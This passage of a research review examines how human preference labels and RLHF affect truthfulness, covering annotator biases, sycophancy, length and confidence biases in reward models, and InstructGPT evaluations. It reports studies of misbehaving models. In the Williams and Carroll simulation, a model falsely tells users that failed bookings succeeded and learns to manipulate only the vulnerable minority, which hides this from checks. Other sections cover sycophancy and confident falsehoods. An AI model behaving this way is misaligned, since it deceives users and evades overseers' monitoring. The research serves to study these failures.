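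This comparison is indirect because the two kinds of error differ in more than the knowledge they require. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would need to test what readers know beforehand, then show the same false statement to those who know the subject and those who don't. Yazan and colleagues come closest in one respect, because they found that people who understood chatbots better were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but this is knowledge of chatbots rather than of forests.

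### Time, effort and the decision to check

Annotators can look up facts they don't know, and Hosking and colleagues told theirs to use Wikipedia or Google, but the pay suggests they had little time to do so. Workers received £0.60 for checking a pair of texts for errors, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes for a typical pair. In that time they had to read the request, sometimes a whole news article, and two answers, then consider every kind of error for each answer. Pay was fixed per pair, so workers who stopped to search earned less per hour.

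That is suggestive, but the experiment did not give some workers more time than others, so it cannot measure the effect of time pressure. Yazan and colleagues studied whether people check answers when they are free to do so. Participants answered six questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the chatbot's answers were correct and three were wrong. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They were paid £0.10 for each question they answered.

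Many participants still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked an answer depended mostly on their attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. Some checked every time, even when the chatbot was right, because they assumed the questions were too hard for it. Others never felt the need to check. This is a serious problem for preference labels because checking helps most when people focus on doubtful claims, and these participants did not do that well.

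Searching also doesn't always help people find the truth. In the same experiment, people who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search did not. This is a correlation, and people may have used web search for the questions they found hardest. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

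In an experiment described in Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*, a fake health assistant made false claims to 477 participants, including that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. Simply providing a button to verify the claims had almost no effect. When participants could choose whether to use it, exactly half did, and those who checked trusted the chatbot much less afterwards. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, so checking might not have the same effect on everyone else.

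People miss some errors because they aren't on guard for them, and testing a simple warning can separate this cause from lack of knowledge or time. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues showed 419 people answers to general questions and asked them to rate the accuracy of each from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half of the participants, randomly chosen, saw a warning with each answer that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The answers were otherwise the same.

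People who saw the warning rated false answers lower, by about 0.16 points for subtle errors and 0.26 for blatant ones, while their ratings of true answers stayed practically the same. This means they got better at telling true answers from false ones rather than becoming more suspicious of everything. But the effect was small, and the average rating for subtle errors, 3.13, was still above the middle of the scale. A warning helps readers use knowledge they already have, so it can't help them spot the wrong name for a prizewinner if they don't know who won.

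### Fluency and confidence as evidence

Readers who can't or don't check a claim judge it by other signs. When a person explains something fluently and confidently, that is often a reasonable sign that they know the subject. Hosking and colleagues connect their hypothesis to sociolinguistic research on how a speaker's manner affects their credibility, including an experiment by Lev-Ari and Keysar which found that listeners consider non-native speakers less believable. Language models weaken the connection between manner and knowledge because they can write about an invented fact as smoothly as about a real one.

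Hosking and colleagues' experiment provides the best evidence that confidence itself misleads readers, because hidden instructions made the same models answer the same kinds of request in different tones. Such experiments are difficult because changing the tone can also change the content. When told to be cautious, the models refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and their remaining answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers therefore needed their own error counts to show that the crowd's judgements had become less accurate, rather than just reflecting a real change in the accuracy of the answers.

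Yazan and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth instead of its confidence. Each participant used either a warm or a neutral chatbot throughout. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it was warm. Warmth did not noticeably affect whether they decided to check, so it seems to work by making people more ready to accept an answer.

The health assistant experiment, by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, also compared styles. One version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies gradually, while the other replied instantly and impersonally. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trusted the friendlier version more, even when its claims were what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar attribute this to friendliness weakening the "negative machine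 heuristic", the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

Pleasant chatbot styles may not all make people miss more errors. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, reports an experiment with a difficult quiz in which a chatbot's good etiquette made people less susceptible to its errors. Politeness is different from warmth, and a polite chatbot may leave more room for disagreement than a friendly one.

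Mistakes in programming answers can in principle be found by testing. Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found misinformation in 52% of them, according to Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024). The answers were also wordier than those by human programmers. Hosking and colleagues, citing the study's 2023 version, report that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, and that Kabir and colleagues attribute this to a verbose, chatty style. The number of preferred answers that were wrong cannot be calculated from these two percentages. Someone might also spot a mistake in an answer and still find it more useful than the alternative.

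People do not do well at detecting deliberate deception, which is a harder test than hallucination. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. They found that models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it did.

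These results suggest that being false does not make a statement feel less informative. They do not measure how often people miss ordinary errors, because a model that hallucinates is not trying to convince anyone of a particular falsehood. Costello and colleagues also found that the model's arguments for conspiracies were far less effective when it was told to provide only accurate information, which suggests that much of the arguments' effect had come from false claims.

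### One impression for every question

Even when annotators are asked about accuracy separately from qualities such as tone and relevance, their overall impression of an answer can influence how they judge each one. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues tested for it by pairing an answer to a request with a distractor, which was an answer the same model had written for a completely different request.

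Workers marked factual errors and self-contradictions more often in misplaced answers, which responded to a different question, than in other answers by the same model. An accurate guide to something else, for example, is irrelevant to someone who asks how to make sloe gin, but it is still accurate. The instructions told workers to mark such cases as fine for factuality, and across many examples the misplaced answers should contain factual errors about as often as the others.

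Some workers may have taken "factually incorrect" to include giving the wrong answer to the question. That would explain why they marked factual errors, but hardly why they marked self-contradiction, which depends only on the text itself. It seems more likely that workers decided the answer was bad and then found faults to match. Hosking and colleagues similarly suggest that a first impression influences later judgements. The effect depends on the criterion, however, as workers did not mark the misplaced answers as more repetitive, for example.

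A good impression can hide errors in the same way. Crowd workers marked 1.2% of assertive answers as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. When the models had no special instruction, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. The researchers' counts are again small, but readers can notice repetition without outside knowledge or a search, so the confident tone probably made crowd workers miss it by making the whole answer seem better.

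Hosking and colleagues also found that when workers marked errors in an answer before giving it an overall score, their scores matched the error marks more closely than did scores from people who had only judged quality. They conclude that looking for errors makes people weigh them more. That is plausible, but the halo effect could also explain the result. The same workers gave both the marks and the scores, so a worker who generally disliked an answer could have scored it lower and marked more errors in it.

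*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar merging of criteria in a three-round evaluation of several chatbots. Evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, bias, consistency and whether an answer rested on evidence. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass, including errors supported by citations that only looked convincing. The study is useful for understanding how evaluators go wrong, but it cannot separate the effect of harder tasks from that of fatigue or a different form, because the researchers deliberately changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds.

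### Where people do well

Readers have a fair ability to notice plausible but false statements, and Nahar and colleagues' experiment shows this most clearly. The researchers took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that covers subjects such as health, law and finance, and left out polarising and obscure topics. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote a true answer, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a blatant fabrication. When the question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space, the true answer was white, the subtle fabrication was "a pale violet hue", and the blatant one was neon green, supposedly a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

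Each participant rated six true answers, six subtle fabrications and six blatant ones, all to different questions, so nobody could find an error by comparing two versions. Without a warning, the average ratings were 3.98 for true answers, 3.29 for subtle fabrications and 2.56 for blatant ones. These averages are in the right order, and the differences between them were far larger than the effect of the warning. The typical participant spent about 16 minutes on the 18 answers and some further questions, or less than a minute per answer.

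These fabrications were easier to suspect than many real hallucinations. The researchers asked for them, the subject was usually familiar, and the wording often made them suspicious. The violet answer began with "Surprisingly", and the neon green one sounded like a conspiracy theory. A hallucinated date or a wrong author's name has no such signal. The mean of 3.29 also doesn't show how many people accepted the false answers.

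Even a modest average difference can still be useful for training, because random misses largely average out. Nahar and colleagues recorded likes, dislikes and shares before asking about accuracy, and these followed the same pattern. True answers received the most likes and blatant fabrications the most dislikes. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can therefore carry some information about truth, at least on familiar topics where no other feature of the answers pushes ratings the other way. Confidence did push ratings the other way in Hosking and colleagues' results, and because it biases different readers in the same direction, collecting more labels will not average it out.

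People are also reliable at judging what they can see in an answer. Hosking and colleagues' workers agreed closely about refusals and rated the off-topic answer below the other one more than 97% of the time. Carelessness alone therefore does not explain why they overlooked most factual errors in on-topic answers.

### Readers and trained annotators

Most of these participants were untrained members of the public, so the results may not apply directly to trained annotators. Hosking and colleagues recruited only native English speakers with a perfect approval record on Prolific but did not train them, and suggest that precise instructions, many examples and a knowledgeable, trained group would reduce some of the bias. Commercial projects provide detailed instructions, and an annotator who has worked for weeks on the same kind of answer may learn its typical errors.

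Training would probably help with some causes more than others, because it can teach annotators to judge accuracy separately from tone but can't teach them every fact in every answer. Professional work also involves difficulties that a 16-minute session lacks, such as long and dense texts, and Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators relied more on surface cues under such conditions. The chatbot users in Yazan and colleagues' experiment wanted an answer, whereas annotators are asked to judge answers, which may make them more suspicious from the start.

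An error that someone notices may still have little effect on the label. *Can you imagine?* (Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg, 2025) found that hallucinations lowered people's satisfaction with a company's chatbot, but less so when the chatbot seemed more human. Participants may have recognised the errors and forgiven them. An annotator who does the same will give the false answer a good score.

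## What do preference labels reward besides truth?

An annotator may choose an answer because it is more accurate, but also because it is longer, sounds more certain or agrees with the person who asked. A reward model learns only from these choices, so it learns to give higher scores to whatever the preferred answers have in common. Researchers look for these features in the labels and in the scores of trained reward models. The labels show which answer people chose, but two answers usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. With a reward model, researchers can change one feature of an answer and see how the score changes.

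### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, including how truthful, authoritative and well written they were. They then fitted a logistic regression, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to a response's score, to predict which response people preferred. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in a separate set of pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

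With the other features held equal, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs and biases. This was consistently one of the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness helped too. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. GPT-4 judged truthfulness, so the analysis is little evidence about errors that GPT-4 would also have missed.

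Sharma and colleagues then tested agreement directly with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. A user states each misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers used the reward model from Claude 2's training to score a sycophantic reply, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the mistake. The sycophantic reply scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

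The difference between the two corrections suggests that much of the 95% comes from detail rather than agreement, because a bare correction contains no added detail. The sycophantic replies were also unusually strong, because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest. The test therefore doesn't show how an ordinary sycophantic reply would do, but this selection resembles reinforcement learning, which also searches for high-scoring replies.

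Crowdworkers without internet access made the same comparison between sycophantic replies and explained corrections, with five judging each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers were not the users in the conversations, so the sycophantic replies weren't flattering them. Those who chose a sycophantic reply may have shared the misconception or found the reply more convincing.

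Agreeing with the user is often right, and neither the regression nor the misconceptions show how often labels reward agreement when it is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three datasets: Anthropic's, votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where users compare two models' answers), and Community Alignment, which has labels from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched people's on about 92% of the examples used to check it.

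The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claims | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

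In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn it from them. That seems right for Community Alignment, but Chatbot Arena's users favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. Unlike the regression, these figures also don't control for other qualities, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was better written.

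If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, annotators will often prefer agreement for good reason, and the reward model may learn to favour agreement in general, even with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, and Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) provide evidence consistent with it in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five open reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a standard leaderboard. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the leaderboard's top model did so in 31%. Inability to identify the correct answer does not explain the change, because the models had scored that answer highest before the suggestion was added.

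### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied how much of RLHF's apparent improvement comes from longer answers. Only one of its three datasets, WebGPT, had labels from human annotators. It contains about 19,600 comparisons of long answers to questions. The annotators slightly favored length, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time. The reward model trained on their labels favored length much more strongly, with a correlation of 0.72 between score and length among eight answers to the same question.

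Training with PPO then raised the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and compared the rewards within each group before and after training. The average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so about 98% of the gain came from longer answers. On the other two datasets, longer answers explained about 47% of the gain for upvotes on a technical forum and about 73% for automatically generated preferences.

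The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that knew nothing about content:

$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the answer's length in tokens and $L$ is a target length, 156 for WebGPT. The reward is highest when the answer is exactly $L$ tokens long. A model trained on this reward beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as one trained with the real reward model (58%).

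Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour length themselves. But length alone was not enough to win. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, their picks won only 48% of the time, even though they were longer than the answers from the model trained on the formula. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty steered training away from padding and toward more descriptive text. Readers may have good reason to like longer answers, which can be more informative. But the WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length. When the researchers balanced its training data so that length no longer predicted the choice, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

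Rewarding length encourages a model to include details it is unsure of, and each extra sentence gives the annotator more to check.

Developers have since tried to remove this bias toward longer answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one wrong and one correct. The correct solution was either concise (about 170 words on average) or padded to about 480 words. An unbiased model would pick the correct solution equally often in both versions. The oldest model picked it more often when it was padded, but several recent models, whose training data had been curated to discourage verbosity, picked it less often.

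### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues found that readers rate assertive answers higher, which could reflect a liking for confidence or a dislike of doubt. To separate the two, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted expressions of certainty ("I'm sure") and uncertainty ("I think", "perhaps") in four preference datasets. Annotators disliked hedging but did not reward added certainty. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones, and in direct comparisons annotators chose uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of preferred ones.

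These differences are small, and the counts do not control for content. Writers hedge more when they know less, so some hedged answers may have lost because they were less useful. The reward model trained on these datasets was much more sensitive to phrasing. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with replies in 30 common phrasings. They varied only the phrasing, so content cannot explain the differences in score. The average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of uncertainty.

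*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar result for numerical confidence. The researchers attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence version, whether people had originally preferred or rejected the response. Training a policy with such a reward model rewards it for stating high confidence whether or not its answer is correct.

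Some dislike of hedging is reasonable, because a plain correct answer is more useful than a hedged one. Fein and colleagues therefore ranked answers from best to worst as plain correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong and plain wrong. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and tested whether five reward models followed this ranking. All five preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

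When training removes hedges, readers lose a signal they can use well. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether they would rely on a chatbot's answer to a hard question about a capital city or look it up. Participants relied on hedged answers only about 10% of the time. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain, which suggests that people read an answer without a hedge as confident. In a 50-question game where the chatbot hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time.

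Fein and colleagues also tried to delete individual biases from the finished reward models. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, $h$, before turning it into a score. The researchers averaged $h$ over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference as the direction that encodes hedging. They scaled this direction to length 1, called it $p$, and removed it from every answer:

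$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

This significantly reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and barely affected their accuracy on a general benchmark. The same method reduced length bias. It failed for agreement, because removing the tendency to accept users' wrong suggestions also made the models worse at accepting correct ones. Length and hedging seem to be separable from how the models score answer quality, whereas agreement overlaps with it. That would make sense if the training data mostly rewarded agreement when the user was right.

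### How a small bias grows

The biases in the labels are mostly a few percentage points, yet they can have large effects on the final model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens, using the exact solution to the RLHF objective given earlier. Suppose a user's question implies something false, and let $p$ now be the probability that the starting model agrees. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over the others. Training to the optimum changes the probability of agreeing by

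$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the drift penalty, as before; Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for its inverse. Everything in this expression except $m_1-m_0$ is positive, so agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so a modest bias has little effect on agreement.

With a strong drift penalty, training favors whichever group of answers has the higher average reward. With a weak one, the exponential gives the few highest-scoring answers most of the weight. Suppose all corrections score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −1 and the tenth scores 1. Agreeing answers then have the lower average, and training with $\beta=1$ makes them less common. With $\beta=0.2$, the rare high-scoring ones outweigh the rest, and agreeing answers become more common.

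If a share $q$ of labels prefers an agreeing answer to a correcting one, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ between them. Shapira and colleagues average this gap over all such pairs. They prove that if the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the average gap is positive. Agreement can win a majority of labels in most pairs and still earn less reward on average, because a few pairs in which nearly everyone rejects the agreeing answer can outweigh many narrow majorities.

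The same arithmetic applies to confidence. Suppose 60% of labels favour a confident falsehood over an honest hedge. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. With a drift penalty of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the falsehood by

$$e^{(\ln 1.5)/0.1}=1.5^{10}\approx 58.$$

The table shows the effect on a model that starts out choosing the falsehood 10% of the time and the hedge 90% of the time.

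| Labels favouring the falsehood | Falsehood rate after training, $\beta=0.5$ | Falsehood rate after training, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 12% | 20% |
| 56% | 15% | 55% |
| 60% | 20% | 86% |

The middle row corresponds to a shift of 6 points from an even split, about the largest effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' regression. Training turns a small majority of labels into a near-certainty, whichever answer the majority favours. If 60% of labels favoured the hedge, the same training would divide the odds of the falsehood by 58.

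In real training, developers usually stop before the optimum, and a reward model generalises from many questions instead of fitting each one exactly. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested the prediction by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on a minority of the questions, roughly 30% to 40%.

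They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, a simple form of optimisation called best-of-N sampling. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and more truthful where it favoured correction. Sharma and colleagues' results for Claude 2 were similarly mixed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, while best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced others. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so the labels are not its only source.

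Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for answers that agree with a false belief by just enough to keep such agreement from rising above its starting level. This requires a detector for such answers, and the model being trained could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not train a model with this correction.

### Preferences that people do not recognise as their own

The calculations so far assume that annotators have definite preferences, even if biased ones. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this assumption with a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses, as annotators do, and explained their choices on a separate page. Four times per participant, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen.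 Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the other response, which describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". In other cases, participants reported no swap but gave reasons that matched their original choice. Some people also described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so the 91% includes people who had some awareness of them.

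The figure suggests that an annotator's written reasons are weak evidence of why they chose a label. It is not an error rate for labels, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary annotation and the first choices may have been sound. The participants agreed with the labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time, which is more direct evidence of noise.

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly flipped some of the labels in Anthropic's data and trained reward models on the altered data. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while halving the gap for a larger model took 33%. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, dropped by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, and for the small model it was still above 61% with 30% flipped.

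Random labelling mistakes can weaken how strongly training favours true answers without lowering the reward model's accuracy. If 90% of labels favour a true answer over a false one, the fitted reward gap is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random reduces the majority to 74% and the gap to about 1.05. The true answer still scores higher, so accuracy is unchanged. But with $\beta=0.5$, training now multiplies the odds of the true answer by about 8 instead of 81. Any bias the labellers share can then have relatively more influence.

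Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly disappeared, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Plausible falsehoods probably produce many close pairs. As the labels became less informative, the reward models relied more on length. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were flipped, which left the labels with no information. Best-of-N sampling with that model did no better than picking answers at random, although the scores it gave the chosen answers kept rising as N grew.

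### Users are not annotators

Annotators follow instructions and usually have no stake in the answer, whereas users who click a thumbs-up are often judging a reply to their own opinion or plan. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that labels are more biased toward agreement when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because that person may believe a mistake in the request. Chatbot Arena labels strongly favor agreement with invalid moral claims, which fits the conjecture, but Chatbot Arena also differs from the other datasets in its questions, models and instructions.

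The GPT-4o update mentioned earlier, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, is an example of the risk in a deployed product. OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025, the month of its release, because the model had become sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals. The episode was not a controlled test, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings mattered.

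Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the risk in a simulation. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In each round, they collected conversations, used the best- and worst-rated ones as good and bad examples, and updated the model with KTO, a method similar to DPO that needs only a rating for each answer rather than a comparison between answers.

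One task was booking a restaurant or a trip with a tool that always returned an error, which the simulated user could not see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because the user was pleased and gave a good rating before finding out. In one example, it told a couple that it had booked their anniversary dinner right after the tool reported that the reservation system was down. This is a faithfulness error, because the tool had given the model the correct information. Even a careful user could not have caught the false claim when giving the rating.

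In other tasks, the model learned to encourage drug use or endorse political violence when the user seemed to want that. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have seen few problems. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

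The researchers chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded, and the simulated users may have been easier to please than most real ones, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real feedback has these effects. It does show that average approval can hide the problem, because a model that can tell its users apart can manipulate only a minority of them.

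## Do models trained on preferences make fewer false statements?

Preference labels are biased but contain some information about truth, so training on them could make a model more or less truthful overall. Researchers have tested this by comparing models before and after training, and their results depend heavily on which model they use as the baseline.

Comparing a preference-trained model with its pretrained base measures the combined effect of SFT and preference training, while comparing it with the SFT model comes much closer to isolating the effect of the preference labels. A comparison between two different systems isolates neither effect. For example, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites Walters and Wilder's finding that 55% of GPT-3.5's references in answers to academic queries were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. The two models differ in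 far more than their preference labels, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of those labels.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. These models served as the SFT baseline. The researchers then trained them further with RLHF, using about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. The models are small and old by current standards, but few later experiments have given annotators such good conditions for noticing errors.

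The annotators could check each summary against the original post. The researchers trained them, gave them regular feedback, answered their questions in a chat room and paid them by the hour, so careful checking did not lower their pay. Before seeing the post, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed had they read the post first. The instructions listed accuracy third among six criteria, after how well the summary represented the post and how clear it was.

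Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times larger. To find out what had improved, the researchers asked annotators to rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary that contradicted the post or added anything to it, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. The preference-trained models scored higher than the SFT models on all four ratings, and coverage improved most.

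The gain in accuracy does not seem to come from copying, the shortcut that Ziegler and colleagues' annotators had rewarded. The larger preference-trained model copied slightly less than its SFT counterpart (46.0% compared with 48.9%), and the smaller one slightly more (53.3% compared with 49.0%), as measured by how much of a summary's wording follows the post. The gain does not come from saying less either, because preference training made the summaries longer.

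Other results suggest that the labels contained information about faithfulness. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. Annotators also penalised unsupported additions in summaries of news articles. The researchers examined 20 cases in which annotators strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, and in ten of them the reference summary contained information missing from the article. News sites had written these summaries themselves, so the additions may well have been true, and the annotators were judging faithfulness to the article rather than factuality.

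Even an annotator who can check a summary may value something else more than accuracy. In one comparison, annotators chose between two summaries of a post by a bride-to-be about her anxiety over dress shopping and her problems with her bridal party. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not said. The other accurately reported her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but left out most of the post. Four annotators chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the trade-off, so it does not show how often annotators choose this way.

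The improvement also had a limit. Light training against an earlier reward model produced summaries that people liked better. Heavier training made the summaries worse, even though their predicted quality kept rising. Eventually, people preferred the summaries with lower rewards.

The experiment shows that preference labels can improve faithfulness beyond ordinary SFT, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An average accuracy rating does not show how many summaries contained a false statement. The SFT model was also trained on whatever Reddit users wrote. A fairer baseline would have used careful demonstrations that took annotators as much time as the comparisons, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect them.

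### InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers made in 2021 and early 2022. For the final evaluations, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, and defined a truthful answer as one that is accurate and does not mislead. For example, a summary should not add details, and a reply to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should reject the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. Annotators could still rate a slightly less truthful answer higher if it was much more helpful and the stakes were low.

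The InstructGPT researchers measured hallucination only on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text or answering questions about it, where the answer should contain only information from the input. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of these answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the pretrained model. About 12% of the test prompts were closed-domain, so the result doesn't cover most of what customers asked for.

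These error counts come from annotators, and Hosking and colleagues found that people can miss many errors even with the source on the screen. If annotators missed the same share of both models' errors, InstructGPT would still have made about half as many errors as GPT-3. But if, for illustration, they caught half of GPT-3's errors and only a quarter of InstructGPT's, the true rates would be 82% and 84%, and the improvement would disappear. Nothing in the experiment suggests a gap in detection that large, but Wen and colleagues' later finding that preference training can mislead evaluators makes some gap plausible.

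OpenAI's annotators had more training than Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, and the researchers generally told them to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. However, none of the four hiring criteria directly tested whether they could find factual errors. The criteria covered recognising sensitive content, agreeing with the researchers' rankings, writing good answers to sensitive prompts, and knowing which groups' sensitive topics they could judge.

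#### Did RLHF hallucinate more than SFT?

InstructGPT hallucinated at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3, which supports the claim that SFT and preference training together reduced hallucination. Some accounts claim that InstructGPT hallucinated more than the SFT model, which would mean that the preference labels made hallucination worse. The two rates can't confirm or refute this, because neither is for the SFT model.

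Comparing InstructGPT directly with the SFT model would not isolate the effect of the labels either, because InstructGPT did not start from that model. The researchers trained the SFT model on the annotators' example answers for 16 passes through the data. They started InstructGPT from a separate model trained for only two passes, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in, and they mixed in more of that text during PPO. The difference in passes could matter because longer fine-tuning did more damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment.

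The models may also have differed in how much they wrote. In a separate test of offensive language, the SFT model produced the least toxic text, but annotators liked its text least and found its continuations of the prompts least natural. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that its responses may have been very short or degenerate. A model that writes little has few chances to make things up, so a lower share of hallucinated answers would not necessarily make it more reliable.

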